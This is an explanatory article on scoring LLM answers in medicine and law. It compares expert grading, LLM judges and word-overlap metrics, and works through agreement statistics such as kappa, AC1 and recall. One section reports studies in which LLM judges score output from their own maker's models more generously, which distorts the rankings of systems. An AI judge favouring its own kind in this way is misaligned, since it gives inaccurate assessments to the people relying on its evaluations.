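# Automated Scoring and Expert Judgment in Domain-Specific Question Answering

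## Answers, scorers and measures of agreement

Domain-specific question answering means answering questions that require specialist knowledge, as in medicine, law or finance. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, now answer such questions in free prose, and people who build or buy these systems need to know how good the answers are. An expert can grade the answers, a formula can compare each one with a reference answer, or a second LLM can act as judge. These methods often give different grades to the same text, and much of the research examines when the two cheaper, automated methods can replace expert grading.

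Suppose the question is what a doctor should give an adult with anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, and how. An expert has written this answer for comparison: "Give adrenaline 0.5 mg by intramuscular injection into the outer thigh, and repeat after five minutes if there is no improvement." Answer A reads: "Give adrenaline 0.5 mg by intravenous injection, and repeat after five minutes if there is no improvement." Answer B reads: "Inject half a milligram of epinephrine into the thigh muscle straight away. No better in five minutes? Same again."

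Answer A copies nearly all of the expert's wording but is dangerous, because injecting that dose directly into a vein can cause a fatal heart rhythm. Answer B is correct, though it shares few words with the expert's version. A marking key works for multiple-choice questions because they have a fixed list of acceptable responses, but this question has no such list. Scoring it requires knowing that adrenaline and epinephrine are the same drug and that the route of injection matters far more than the phrasing. It also requires deciding whether B should lose marks for leaving out the call for help.

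### Three kinds of scorer

Researchers usually check other scorers against experts. A clinician or lawyer reads an answer and rates it, passes or fails it, or chooses between it and another answer, often using a rubric (a list of written criteria). Experts are slow and expensive. They also disagree with one another, so their ratings contain some error.

Formulas compare each answer with a reference answer, usually written by an expert. An overlap metric such as ROUGE or BLEU scores an answer by the words it shares with the reference, and would very probably score Answer A higher than Answer B. An embedding metric such as BERTScore turns words into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are close together for words used in similar ways. It scores an answer by how close its vectors are to those of the reference. This helps with "epinephrine", but may not help much with "intravenous", which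 appears in the same sort of sentence as "intramuscular".

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. Pointwise judging scores one answer on a scale, pairwise judging picks the better of two, and pass-or-fail judging checks one answer for a defined fault. The prompt may include a reference answer or a rubric. An LLM judge can treat the route of injection as important, but it also has faults, such as a bias toward whichever answer comes first in the prompt. Use of LLM judges has grown quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used one: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

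### What a score can be about

An answer is factually accurate if its claims are true, and faithful if they follow from a given source. Suppose a system has to answer a question about anaphylaxis from an old hospital leaflet that recommends giving an antihistamine first. Repeating that advice would be faithful but inaccurate, while recommending adrenaline would be accurate but unfaithful. Li and colleagues call both properties "factuality", as do many of the studies they reviewed. This causes no problems when the source is correct and current.

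Relevance is whether the answer addresses the question, and completeness is whether it contains everything the question calls for. A paragraph on the history of allergy research would be accurate but irrelevant. Answer B is accurate and relevant, but an examiner could still call it incomplete. Usefulness, which Li and colleagues list separately as "utility", is whether the answer serves the asker's purpose.

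"Consensus" can mean two things. Panel consensus is the majority or median rating that a group of experts gives to one answer. If five clinicians rate Answer B at 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the median is 4. Professional consensus is the view accepted in a field, for example in current guidelines. A panel whose members all trained under a superseded guideline could agree perfectly with one another and still contradict the view their profession now accepts.

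### Comparing a judge with experts

Suppose experts pass 90 of 100 answers and fail the other 10. A judge then marks the same answers and fails 2 of the 10 bad ones and 3 of the 90 good ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| Experts fail | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match, here (87 + 2) / 100 = 0.89. A judge that passed all 100 answers without reading them would have reached 0.90, so this figure does not show that the judge is good.

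Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. It compares the raw agreement, a, with the agreement e that would arise if experts and judge kept their own pass rates but gave their verdicts independently of each other. With p for the experts' pass rate and q for the judge's:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e), where e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Here the agreement expected by chance is e = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86. The judge's agreement exceeds chance by 0.03 out of a possible 0.14, so kappa is 0.03 / 0.14, or about 0.21. The scorer that accepts every answer has a kappa of zero.

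Gwet's AC1 has the same form and a different idea of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argued that agreement by chance happens only when at least one rater guesses, and that raters guess on only part of the items. A guess between two labels matches the other rating half the time. How often raters guess is unobservable, so Gwet approximated it by how evenly the ratings spread over the two labels, as 4m(1 − m), where m is the average of the two pass rates. An even split then counts as a sign of much guessing and a lopsided one as a sign of little. Half of that quantity is the chance term:

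AC1 = (a − g) / (1 − g), where g = 2m(1 − m)

In the example m = 0.925, g is about 0.14, and AC1 comes out at about 0.87.

Recall of faulty answers, the simplest of the four measures, is the share of answers failed by experts that the judge also failed, here 2 out of 10, or 0.20. Medical researchers call this measure sensitivity, and in this case the condition to detect is a fault.

The same table gives a raw agreement of 0.89, a kappa of 0.21, an AC1 of 0.87 and a recall of 0.20. The 87 answers that both the experts and the scorer passed account for nearly all of the raw agreement, and for nearly all of AC1, which subtracts little for chance agreement. Kappa subtracts most of them as agreement expected from the pass rates alone. Recall excludes them because it is calculated only from the answers the experts failed.

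The difference is clearer when the mix of answers changes. Suppose the set gains 80 more faulty answers, making 90 of each kind, and the judge still catches one faulty answer in five and fails one good answer in thirty. Raw agreement drops from 0.89 to 0.58 and AC1 from 0.87 to 0.27, while kappa moves only from 0.21 to 0.17 and recall does not change. Raw agreement and AC1 were high in the original set because most of its answers were good, and the judge usually passes good answers.

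A real case shows the opposite pattern of error at the same raw agreement. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering on statutes and regulations, compared an LLM judge with human raters on answers by GPT-4o. They agreed on 88.3% of answers. Another 10.8% were failed by the judge but passed by humans, sometimes because the answer was consistent with the facts but underspecified. The judge passed the remaining 0.9%, which humans failed. Those percentages imply a kappa of about 0.74 and a recall of about 0.97 for the answers humans failed.

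| | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Recall of faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example judge, 10% of answers faulty | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Rubber stamp, same answers | 0.90 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Example judge, 50% of answers faulty | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Judge in *Beyond Case Law* | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

A hospital that wants to stop dangerous answers before patients read them should look at recall, and the example judge's recall is low enough to rule it out. The hospital also needs to look at precision, because a judge that fails every answer has a recall of 1. Precision is the share of the judge's fails that experts also failed, which is 2 out of 5 in the example. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) describes a clinical judge with perfect recall but low precision. On 120 answers, it flagged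 every one that most of the human raters called unsafe, but it flagged 44% of the answers while the humans flagged 6.7%, so only 15% of its flags were right. Such a judge can serve as a first screen, with clinicians reading whatever it flags, but it is useless for estimating how often a system is unsafe.

Kappa is the right measure of whether a judge can tell good answers from bad. Raw agreement has a narrower use, which is predicting how often the judge and expert will agree on more answers with the same mix of passes and fails. It is also a fair summary of a judge when passes and fails are about equally common.

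Researchers disagree about what AC1 is suited for. In Gwet's example, two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. They agree on 118 positives, disagree on 7 people, and never agree on a negative. Raw agreement is 0.94, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet regarded this as a paradox and AC1 as the solution. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) also supported AC1. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. For one feature on which nearly all the trials were alike, observed agreement was 0.84, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. They concluded that using AC1 might always be appropriate.

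Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that the term AC1 subtracts is an expected rate of disagreement. If two raters with the same pass rate m decide independently, they are expected to disagree on a proportion 2m(1 − m) of items. For a fixed raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the labels become more unbalanced, even though chance agreement is then more likely. In their extreme example, two raters each give the positive label to 90% of items, and their positive labels overlap as little as possible. They agree on 80% of items, but kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke also warn against describing AC1 with the usual verbal scale ("moderate", "substantial", "almost perfect"), which Landis and Koch created for kappa.

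Vach and Gerke have the better argument for checking judges of specialist answers. In Gwet's table the raters never agree on a negative, and if the negatives were dangerous medical answers, a coefficient near zero would be the right warning. AC1 also gives the rubber stamp 0.89, a higher score than it gives a judge that catches some faulty answers. But when one label is rare, kappa depends on a handful of cases. The 95% confidence interval around Zec and colleagues' kappa of 0.04 ran from −1 to 1, so it supports no conclusion either way. Recall is no more stable, since a 95% interval around 2 out of 10 runs from about 0.06 to 0.51. No coefficient can make up for having only ten faulty answers in a sample. The remedy is to collect more of them and to print the four counts so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they trust.

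### Graded ratings and skew in legal retrieval

Many expert ratings are grades on a scale, and a judge can then be wrong by a little or by a lot. It can also put answers in the right order while using the scale differently from the experts. Kendall's tau measures order alone. Take every pair of items, count the pairs that judge and experts put in the same order (C) and those they put in opposite orders (D), and, if there are no ties:

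τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated ones come out near 0.

Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked which of these statistics to trust when choosing a judge for legal research. The Bloomberg Law systems they had to evaluate use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Using 117 real queries, some from practising attorneys and librarians, they compared six language models as judges with human ratings of how relevant each retrieved passage was to its query. The ratings ran from 1 to 4. Newer models have since replaced all six.

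| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2 (quadratic) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

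AC2 extends AC1 to graded scales and gives partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha, an older chance-corrected coefficient, can do the same. GPT-4o ranks first in every column, but the order of the others depends on the statistic. LLaMA 2 70B matched the exact human grade least often of the six, yet had the second-highest tau. This would be expected if it ranked passages much as experts do but consistently graded too high or too low. It could therefore be used to rank passages, but not to count how many deserve a 4.

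The paper mainly addresses skew in ratings of legal answers. In a comparison of two systems, with GPT-4o as the judge, the skewness of the correctness ratings was 0.09, where zero means a symmetric spread. For inaccurate hallucinations (invented content that is also wrong) it was 5.13, because nearly every answer got the same grade. When some 90% of ratings fall in one category, the agreement expected by chance in kappa and alpha approaches 1. This leaves little room for agreement above chance, so the coefficient can fall even when the raters rarely differ. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) documents the effect in web search, where kappa fell towards zero in groups of queries and documents with nearly uniform labels, while AC1 continued to vary. Pradhan and colleagues therefore recommend AC2 for skewed ratings and rank correlations for order, and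 advise against choosing a judge on any single figure.

The last piece of advice is sound, but the case for AC2 is weaker than it looks, because the paper gives agreement figures only for search relevance and none for hallucinations, where the skew was worst. The gap between GPT-4o's kappa of 0.35 and its AC2 of 0.78 also does not measure the effect of skew, because most of it probably comes from partial credit for near misses. Plain kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as complete disagreement, and alpha, which has the same problem with skew as kappa, is already 0.70. AC2 also shares the property that Vach and Gerke object to in AC1. It is high when one grade dominates, which would favor a judge that never notices a hallucination.

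Correlation can also overstate how closely an LLM judge agrees with human raters. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 LLM judges with human raters. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human ratings, but only 27 of those also had a kappa in the range that human raters reached with one another.

### Single answers and whole systems

Everything so far concerns answer-level agreement, which is agreement on the score of each answer. Often only system-level agreement matters, which is agreement on the average scores or the ranking of whole systems. For example, a hospital choosing between two products wants to know which is better overall. A judge can be good at either one and poor at the other.

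Suppose system A truly gets 80% of questions right and system B 70%. A judge that gives the wrong verdict on a random fifth of answers will report pass rates of about 68% and 62%. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, but A still leads, and more questions make the lead clearer. With 100 questions per system, the gap is smaller than its standard error; with 1,000, it is nearly three times as large. A second judge makes no mistakes about system A but passes half of B's wrong answers, perhaps because of B's style. It reports 80% for A and 85% for B. This judge is right on 92.5% of individual answers, against 80% for the first, yet it ranks the wrong system higher, and adding questions only makes that ranking look more certain.

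Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, make this argument in general terms. Tests of judges on single answers measure how many errors a judge makes, but not how those errors are distributed over systems, which determines the ranking. They had 48 judges (each a combination of a model and a scoring method) score the responses of 63 systems to 500 instructions, and compared the resulting rankings with one derived from human votes. The best judges reached a tau of about 0.8, and the judges that did best on an established answer-level test were not always the best at ranking systems. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) reports the same mismatch and adds that automatic rankings get much worse when the systems are close in quality, which is when a buyer most needs a ranking.

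More recent judges with low agreement on individual answers also differ widely in how well they rank systems. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-judge 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. Answer-level agreement with the voters was low for every judge, with a median kappa of 0.22. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did. Each had a tau of 0.89, with two of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. Claude Opus 5.5, with a kappa of 0.20, had a tau of 0.67, with six pairs wrong, and GPT-6 Luna had a tau of 0.17.

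Part of the reason is that Opus 5.5 scored systems from Anthropic, its own maker, more generously than voters did, and placed Claude Opus 4 fourth where voters placed it seventh. Flash-Lite favoured Google's systems at least as strongly, but voters had already ranked a Google system first, so this bias distorted its ranking less. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus 5.5 still did not reliably recover the voters' preference on 8 of the 23 pairs where they had a clear one. Each contest had a single vote from an anonymous user, so part of the low kappa is noise from the voters. The requests were general chat, so the results are only weak evidence about medicine or law, though nothing in the mechanism is specific to chat.

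Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text that its own model wrote, is the standard example of an error that does not average out. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, name it among the biases that distort comparisons between models. It can reverse a ranking. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search systems, human assessors rated certain benchmark orderings of documents above every ordering produced by a language model, while the LLM judges placed all of the language models' orderings at the top.

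### Agreement among the experts

A kappa of 0.50 between judge and expert may be poor or as good as anyone could get, depending on how well a second expert would have done in the judge's place. Careful studies therefore report human–human agreement, how often experts agree with one another on the same items, beside every figure for a judge. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the authors, who could see the official answers, reached a kappa of 0.88 with each other, so the judge's 0.74 leaves visible room for improvement.

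*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.47 between two independent clinicians on 50 responses. One LLM judge reached 0.55 with the stricter clinician, about the same as the agreement between the clinicians, though the small sample left a wide interval of 0.30 to 0.77. Another judge reached 0.26. Without the clinicians' kappa for comparison, a reader might have dismissed both judges, although only the second clearly fell short.

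The comparison is fair only if both sides use the same statistic, items and scale. It also depends on how the experts' ratings are combined into one verdict. Li and colleagues cite a study in which a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of experts on 51%. Both figures describe agreement with experts, but only the second measures agreement with the panel's consensus.

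An automated judge that agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another may still not be equivalent to an expert. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha were designed to measure the reliability of human labelling, and rest on assumptions about how people label that machines may not meet. Clinicians usually disagree over borderline answers, but a judge with the same kappa may assess those well and miss one kind of fault, such as the wrong route for an injection.

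## How experts rate answers and how often they agree

Researchers usually use agreement between experts as the standard for an LLM judge, but that agreement can vary widely within a profession. The same physicians can agree closely or hardly at all about the same answers, depending on what researchers ask them to rate and in what form.

### Choosing the raters and hiding the source

Evaluations often recruit raters from a narrow group. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated language models' answers. In 51 of them, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty, and 22 studies relied on only one or two raters. Colleagues from one department are easy to recruit, but their shared training can lead them to miss the same errors. For example, five kidney specialists could all overlook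 a drug interaction that a pharmacist would notice.

Raters also have to suit the criterion. Yang, Ko and Woo found clinicians rating how understandable or empathetic an answer would be to patients, which patients are better placed to judge. When some questions fall outside the raters' expertise, researchers can let raters abstain. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, did this with ten physicians, most of them from neurology departments, who graded answers to flashcard questions from across medicine. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Abstentions leave fewer ratings for hard questions, but without that option the physicians would have had to guess, and readers of the data couldn't have identified which ratings were guesses.

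Blinding means hiding from raters which system or person wrote an answer. It is easy to do and prevents raters from marking down an answer because a chatbot wrote it. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies, of which only 41 reported blinding their raters and 80 gave no information about it. *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* found full blinding in only 6 of 24 studies. Blinded raters still have clues to who wrote an answer, because chatbots tend to write longer answers than physicians do, and the length itself may affect their ratings.

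### Whole answers or single sentences

A rater can give one verdict on an entire answer or judge it piece by piece. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested both formats on 100 questions that patients had asked a health app. Each question had three answers, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers hired six physicians through a freelance site and had three of them rate each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it told the patient about risks. For the sentence-by-sentence format, they sampled six sentences from each answer and showed each one highlighted in context.

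| Criterion | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The figures are Randolph's kappa, another chance-corrected coefficient, and the ranges come from two ways of scoring the sentences. The pattern makes sense because a physician can check a sentence that states a dose more or less on its own, whereas relevance depends on what the sentence contributes to the rest. A sentence of background may look irrelevant in isolation but be useful in the full answer. Neither format worked well for risks, because the usual fault is a missing warning. A rater scoring Answer B in the anaphylaxis example one sentence at a time would have no sentence to mark for the missing call for help.

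The rating format also changed the ranking of physicians, GPT-4 and Llama. When raters judged whole answers, the physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness, well behind GPT-4 at 0.92 and Llama at 0.93. When raters judged sentence by sentence, the physicians' answers scored 0.99, ahead of GPT-4 at 0.98 and Llama at 0.93. The physicians' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters judging whole answers mistook length for correctness.

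The physicians may well have agreed so often on correctness because there were few errors to find. Randolph's kappa assumes that raters choosing by chance would use every label equally often, so, like AC1, it is high when nearly everything passes. With two labels, a kappa of 0.88 corresponds to 94% raw agreement. Two physicians who each passed a random 97% of answers would reach the same figure, and 0.97 is about the average correctness score in the sentence-by-sentence format. The advice to check correctness by the sentence and relevance by the answer is still reasonable, but the apparent length effect supports the first part better than the kappa does.

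Full sentence-by-sentence rating took an average of 460 seconds per answer, against 239 for rating the answer as a whole. At the physicians' pay of $25 an hour, that is about $3.20 against $1.70 per answer. Bologna and colleagues found that rating only three sentences took about as long as rating a whole answer, and the scores correlated above 0.8 with those from six sentences. Rating three sentences is a sensible way to score a system but a poor way to clear a particular answer for a patient. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer were dangerous, a random three would miss it five times in eight.

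### Rubric scores or pairwise choices

Raters can score each answer against a rubric or choose the better of two. To find out which format measures quality better, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on either. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created one using 30 legal tasks from a collection by Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks included finding the right form for a contested proxy statement and summarising what counts as "remuneration" under an anti-kickback law. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write each piece of work at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", which differed in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. They measured each format's validity by how closely its results matched the intended order of the three levels.

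The raters were 51 practising attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, an attorney saw one output from each of the three levels and either scored all three with an expert-written rubric or compared each possible pair. The attorneys switched formats between tasks. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

| | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
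| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Judgments that favoured the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The first row makes the difference look larger than it is for any one attorney because it pools all the attorneys' judgments on a task before ranking the levels. A modest preference for the better output, shared by many attorneys, produces a nearly perfect ranking. The second row describes single judgments, where random guessing would score 50%. Pooling helped the rubrics much less. When the researchers compared outputs from two levels on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

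The main weakness is that the authors built the levels themselves. An attorney with over 30 years of practice reviewed the method, but the levels differed conspicuously in length, and the higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of pairs. To test the effect of length, the authors had 12 of the attorneys repeat 300 comparisons with the weaker output rewritten to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The authors estimate that length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage above chance. Longer legal work can be better because it covers more, and rewriting may have improved the weaker outputs in other ways. Even so, a win rate below one half makes it unlikely that the attorneys were mainly recognising quality.

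Attorneys with 20 or more years of experience recovered the intended order least often, favouring the higher level in 55.7% of pairwise choices and 50.6% of rubric comparisons. If the levels tracked what lawyers mean by good work, the most senior attorneys should do at least as well as the rest. *JudgmentBench* therefore shows that pairwise choice is fast and lets attorneys detect whatever distinguished these outputs, but not that they judge legal quality better by comparing answers in pairs than by using a rubric.

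The study also doesn't show whether attorneys agree more when they compare outputs or when they score them with a rubric. On a given task and pair of levels, an attorney's preference matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. But they were usually looking at different outputs, because the researchers had generated 50 versions of each, and only three pairs of outputs had more than one judge. Two or more attorneys scored the same output with a rubric only 206 times, with a reliability of 0.442.

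Pairwise choice has two drawbacks that are not apparent in a three-way comparison. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so at the median times above, comparing every pair on one question would take 86 minutes, against 47 for scoring the ten answers with a rubric. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only a sample of the pairs. A choice between two answers also doesn't show whether either is acceptable, and a hospital needs to know if both are dangerous.

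### How many raters, and how to combine them

Averaging several ratings reduces the error of each. For graded scales, researchers often measure reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between answers. If one rater has reliability R, the average of k raters has

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

*Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, a study of answers about diabetic kidney disease, used five raters. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for accuracy was 0.647 for one rater and 0.902 for the average of five, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Each additional rater costs the same but raises the ICC by less than the one before.

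The formula treats differences between raters as noise that cancels out, but sometimes they are not noise. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages. They did not know which model had written each response, and they had practised using the scales together for 90 minutes. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across eight qualities, each rated on a five-point scale. Over all the ratings it was 0.269, and averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to 0.525. The formula implies that it would take 25 such psychiatrists to raise the reliability of the average to 0.90.

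Even that average might not mean much. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 for how well they set out the limits of an AI system. When a more lenient colleague gave a 4, the strict one gave a 2 in 96% of cases, so the average of 3 matched neither one's opinion. In interviews, the lenient psychiatrist described looking first for direct harm, while the strict one wanted responses to take account of the patient's culture. The ICC is low partly because a rater who gives almost every response the same score leaves little variation for it to measure. But the two psychiatrists differed consistently, and adding more raters would not have made that difference an error. They also disagreed more on responses about psychosis and suicide than on those about ADHD, so the disagreement was not limited to trivial cases.

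Consistent leniency can also distort a comparison of systems. The most lenient psychiatrist gave an average score of 4.19, and the strictest gave 3.64. If one had rated only system A and the other only system B, two equally good systems would have appeared about half a point apart. Bologna and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each rater every system's answer to the same question.

A majority vote usually decides pass-or-fail ratings. Philipp and colleagues show how to get one without having every physician rate every question. All ten of their physicians rated a core of 200 questions, each with five answers. Two physicians rated each of the other 3,600 questions, and the tenth joined in when those two failed to produce a majority on at least one answer. The first two ratings produced no majority for 2,770 of 18,000 answers. The extra vote settled 92% of these but also created 120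 new ties, which can happen when one of the first two physicians had abstained. This left 2% of all answers without a verdict. On the core questions, the average kappa was 0.61 between two physicians and 0.71 between one physician and the majority of the other nine. The second figure is higher because a majority vote reduces the effect of individual errors, so a study that compares a judge with a panel should not use the first as its benchmark.

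A majority vote is a poor way to catch rare dangers. Suppose each of three physicians has a 40% chance of noticing a subtle dosing error. A majority will fail the answer 35% of the time, while at least one physician will object 78% of the time. But rejecting answers after a single objection also rejects more good ones. If each physician wrongly fails 5% of good answers, the single-objection rule rejects 14% of them, compared with fewer than 1% under a majority vote.

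Researchers with a fixed budget must also choose between more raters per answer and more questions. Under ordinary sampling theory, more questions give a better estimate of a system's average score, because a second rating of the same answer adds less information than a rating of a new one. Only more raters make the verdict on a particular answer more reliable. More raters can also be the better choice when the task is to show that one model beats another. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations to show that fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each can give more reproducible results. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that even more raters are needed when the simulation accounts for each rater's habits. In one set of safety ratings, the best number rose from 40 per item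 to 100. Few projects could pay for that many physicians or lawyers, so most studies of specialist answers will have to accept noisy labels.

### Why physicians disagree in HealthBench

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, provides an unusually large record of expert disagreement. Physicians decided whether a chatbot's response to a medical conversation met a written criterion, such as one about emergency referrals. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The judgments came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of judgments were passes, two physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, and the split rate implies a kappa of only about 0.37.

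Borgohain and Mariathas modelled each judgment as the sum of an overall average, a physician effect, a criterion effect and a remainder. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance and the criterion 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Few physicians were therefore consistently strict or lenient, unlike the three psychiatrists. A specific yes-or-no criterion probably leaves less room for personal standards than a five-point scale for a broad quality, though the two studies also differ in subject and in number of raters.

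Only part of the 81.8% is disagreement between physicians. The model has no term for the individual response, so the remainder also includes variation that arises because some responses meet a criterion and others do not. A rough calculation from the published split rate suggests that a little under 60 of the 82 percentage points are disagreement about the same case, and the rest are differences between responses that physicians agree on.

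The disagreement was difficult to explain. The criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of it. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the split rate by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians disagreed no less when they graded within their own specialty. This is weak evidence against matching raters to topics, because the authors had to infer specialties from the cases each physician had graded.

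The clearest finding concerns uncertainty. Separate groups of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by whether information was missing or medical knowledge was unsettled.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split, against no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

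If a parent asks for a dose without giving the child's weight, one physician may accept a general range, while another may want the response to ask for the weight first. When the medical evidence is unsettled, physicians can agree that a good response should say so. The confidence interval is consistent with a modest effect of medical uncertainty on agreement, but not with one as large as that of missing context.

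Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling such gaps in the test material. That would help if the aim is to compare systems on medical knowledge. But real patients leave things out, and a test without gaps cannot show how well a system handles missing information. The benefit would also be limited, since the uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The data also have limits that no analysis can remove. Exactly two physicians rated 94% of cases, so nearly every split is one against one, with no majority to show which rating was unusual. No physician graded the same case twice, so a split may reflect two settled views or a judgment that the same physician would have made differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas also report that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on those in between. But they measured quality by the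 share of physicians who passed a response, and with two raters a share of one half is itself a split. When they excluded the judgment in question from the quality measure, the effect remained but explained only 3% of the variation.

### An expert rating as a reference with known error

Researchers can estimate the error in expert ratings and allow for it. Suppose every HealthBench case has a correct verdict, all physicians are equally accurate, and they make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability r, two of them agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². Setting this equal to the observed agreement of 77.5% gives r of about 0.87. A judge that never made a mistake would then agree with a single physician only about 87% of the time, because the physician would be wrong in the other 13% of cases.

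Those assumptions are optimistic, because experts who share the same training or preference for long answers make some of the same mistakes. A judge that shared the preference would look better than it is, so a study needs evidence of correctness besides agreement, such as a current guideline or errors that the researchers planted in the answers.

If experts disagree because a question leaves out a fact, the researchers can supply it. If they disagree through carelessness, another rater can usually resolve the disagreement. But if they hold different standards, as the three psychiatrists did, there is no single correct label for a judge to reproduce, and the separate ratings are more informative than their average.

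## Scores based on shared words and embeddings

Once an expert has written a reference answer, a formula can compare any number of answers with it with almost no extra work, whereas an expert who rates answers has to read every new one. The most common formulas count shared words or compare word vectors. Researchers developed them mainly for translations and summaries, where wording close to the reference is usually a good sign, but in a specialist answer a single word can decide whether the advice is safe.

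### Counting shared words

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 to score automatic summaries against summaries written by people. ROUGE-1, its simplest version, compares single words. Recall here means the share of the reference's words that also appear in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference. F1 combines the two:

R = matching words / words in the reference

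P = matching words / words in the answer

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Lin emphasised recall because a good summary should contain the main points of the reference. Studies of question answering often report F1, which also penalises padding.

Aspirin can bring on Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness, in children with influenza. Suppose the reference answer is "Do not give aspirin to children with influenza." Answer A is "Give aspirin to children with influenza," and Answer B is "Aspirin should be avoided in paediatric flu patients."

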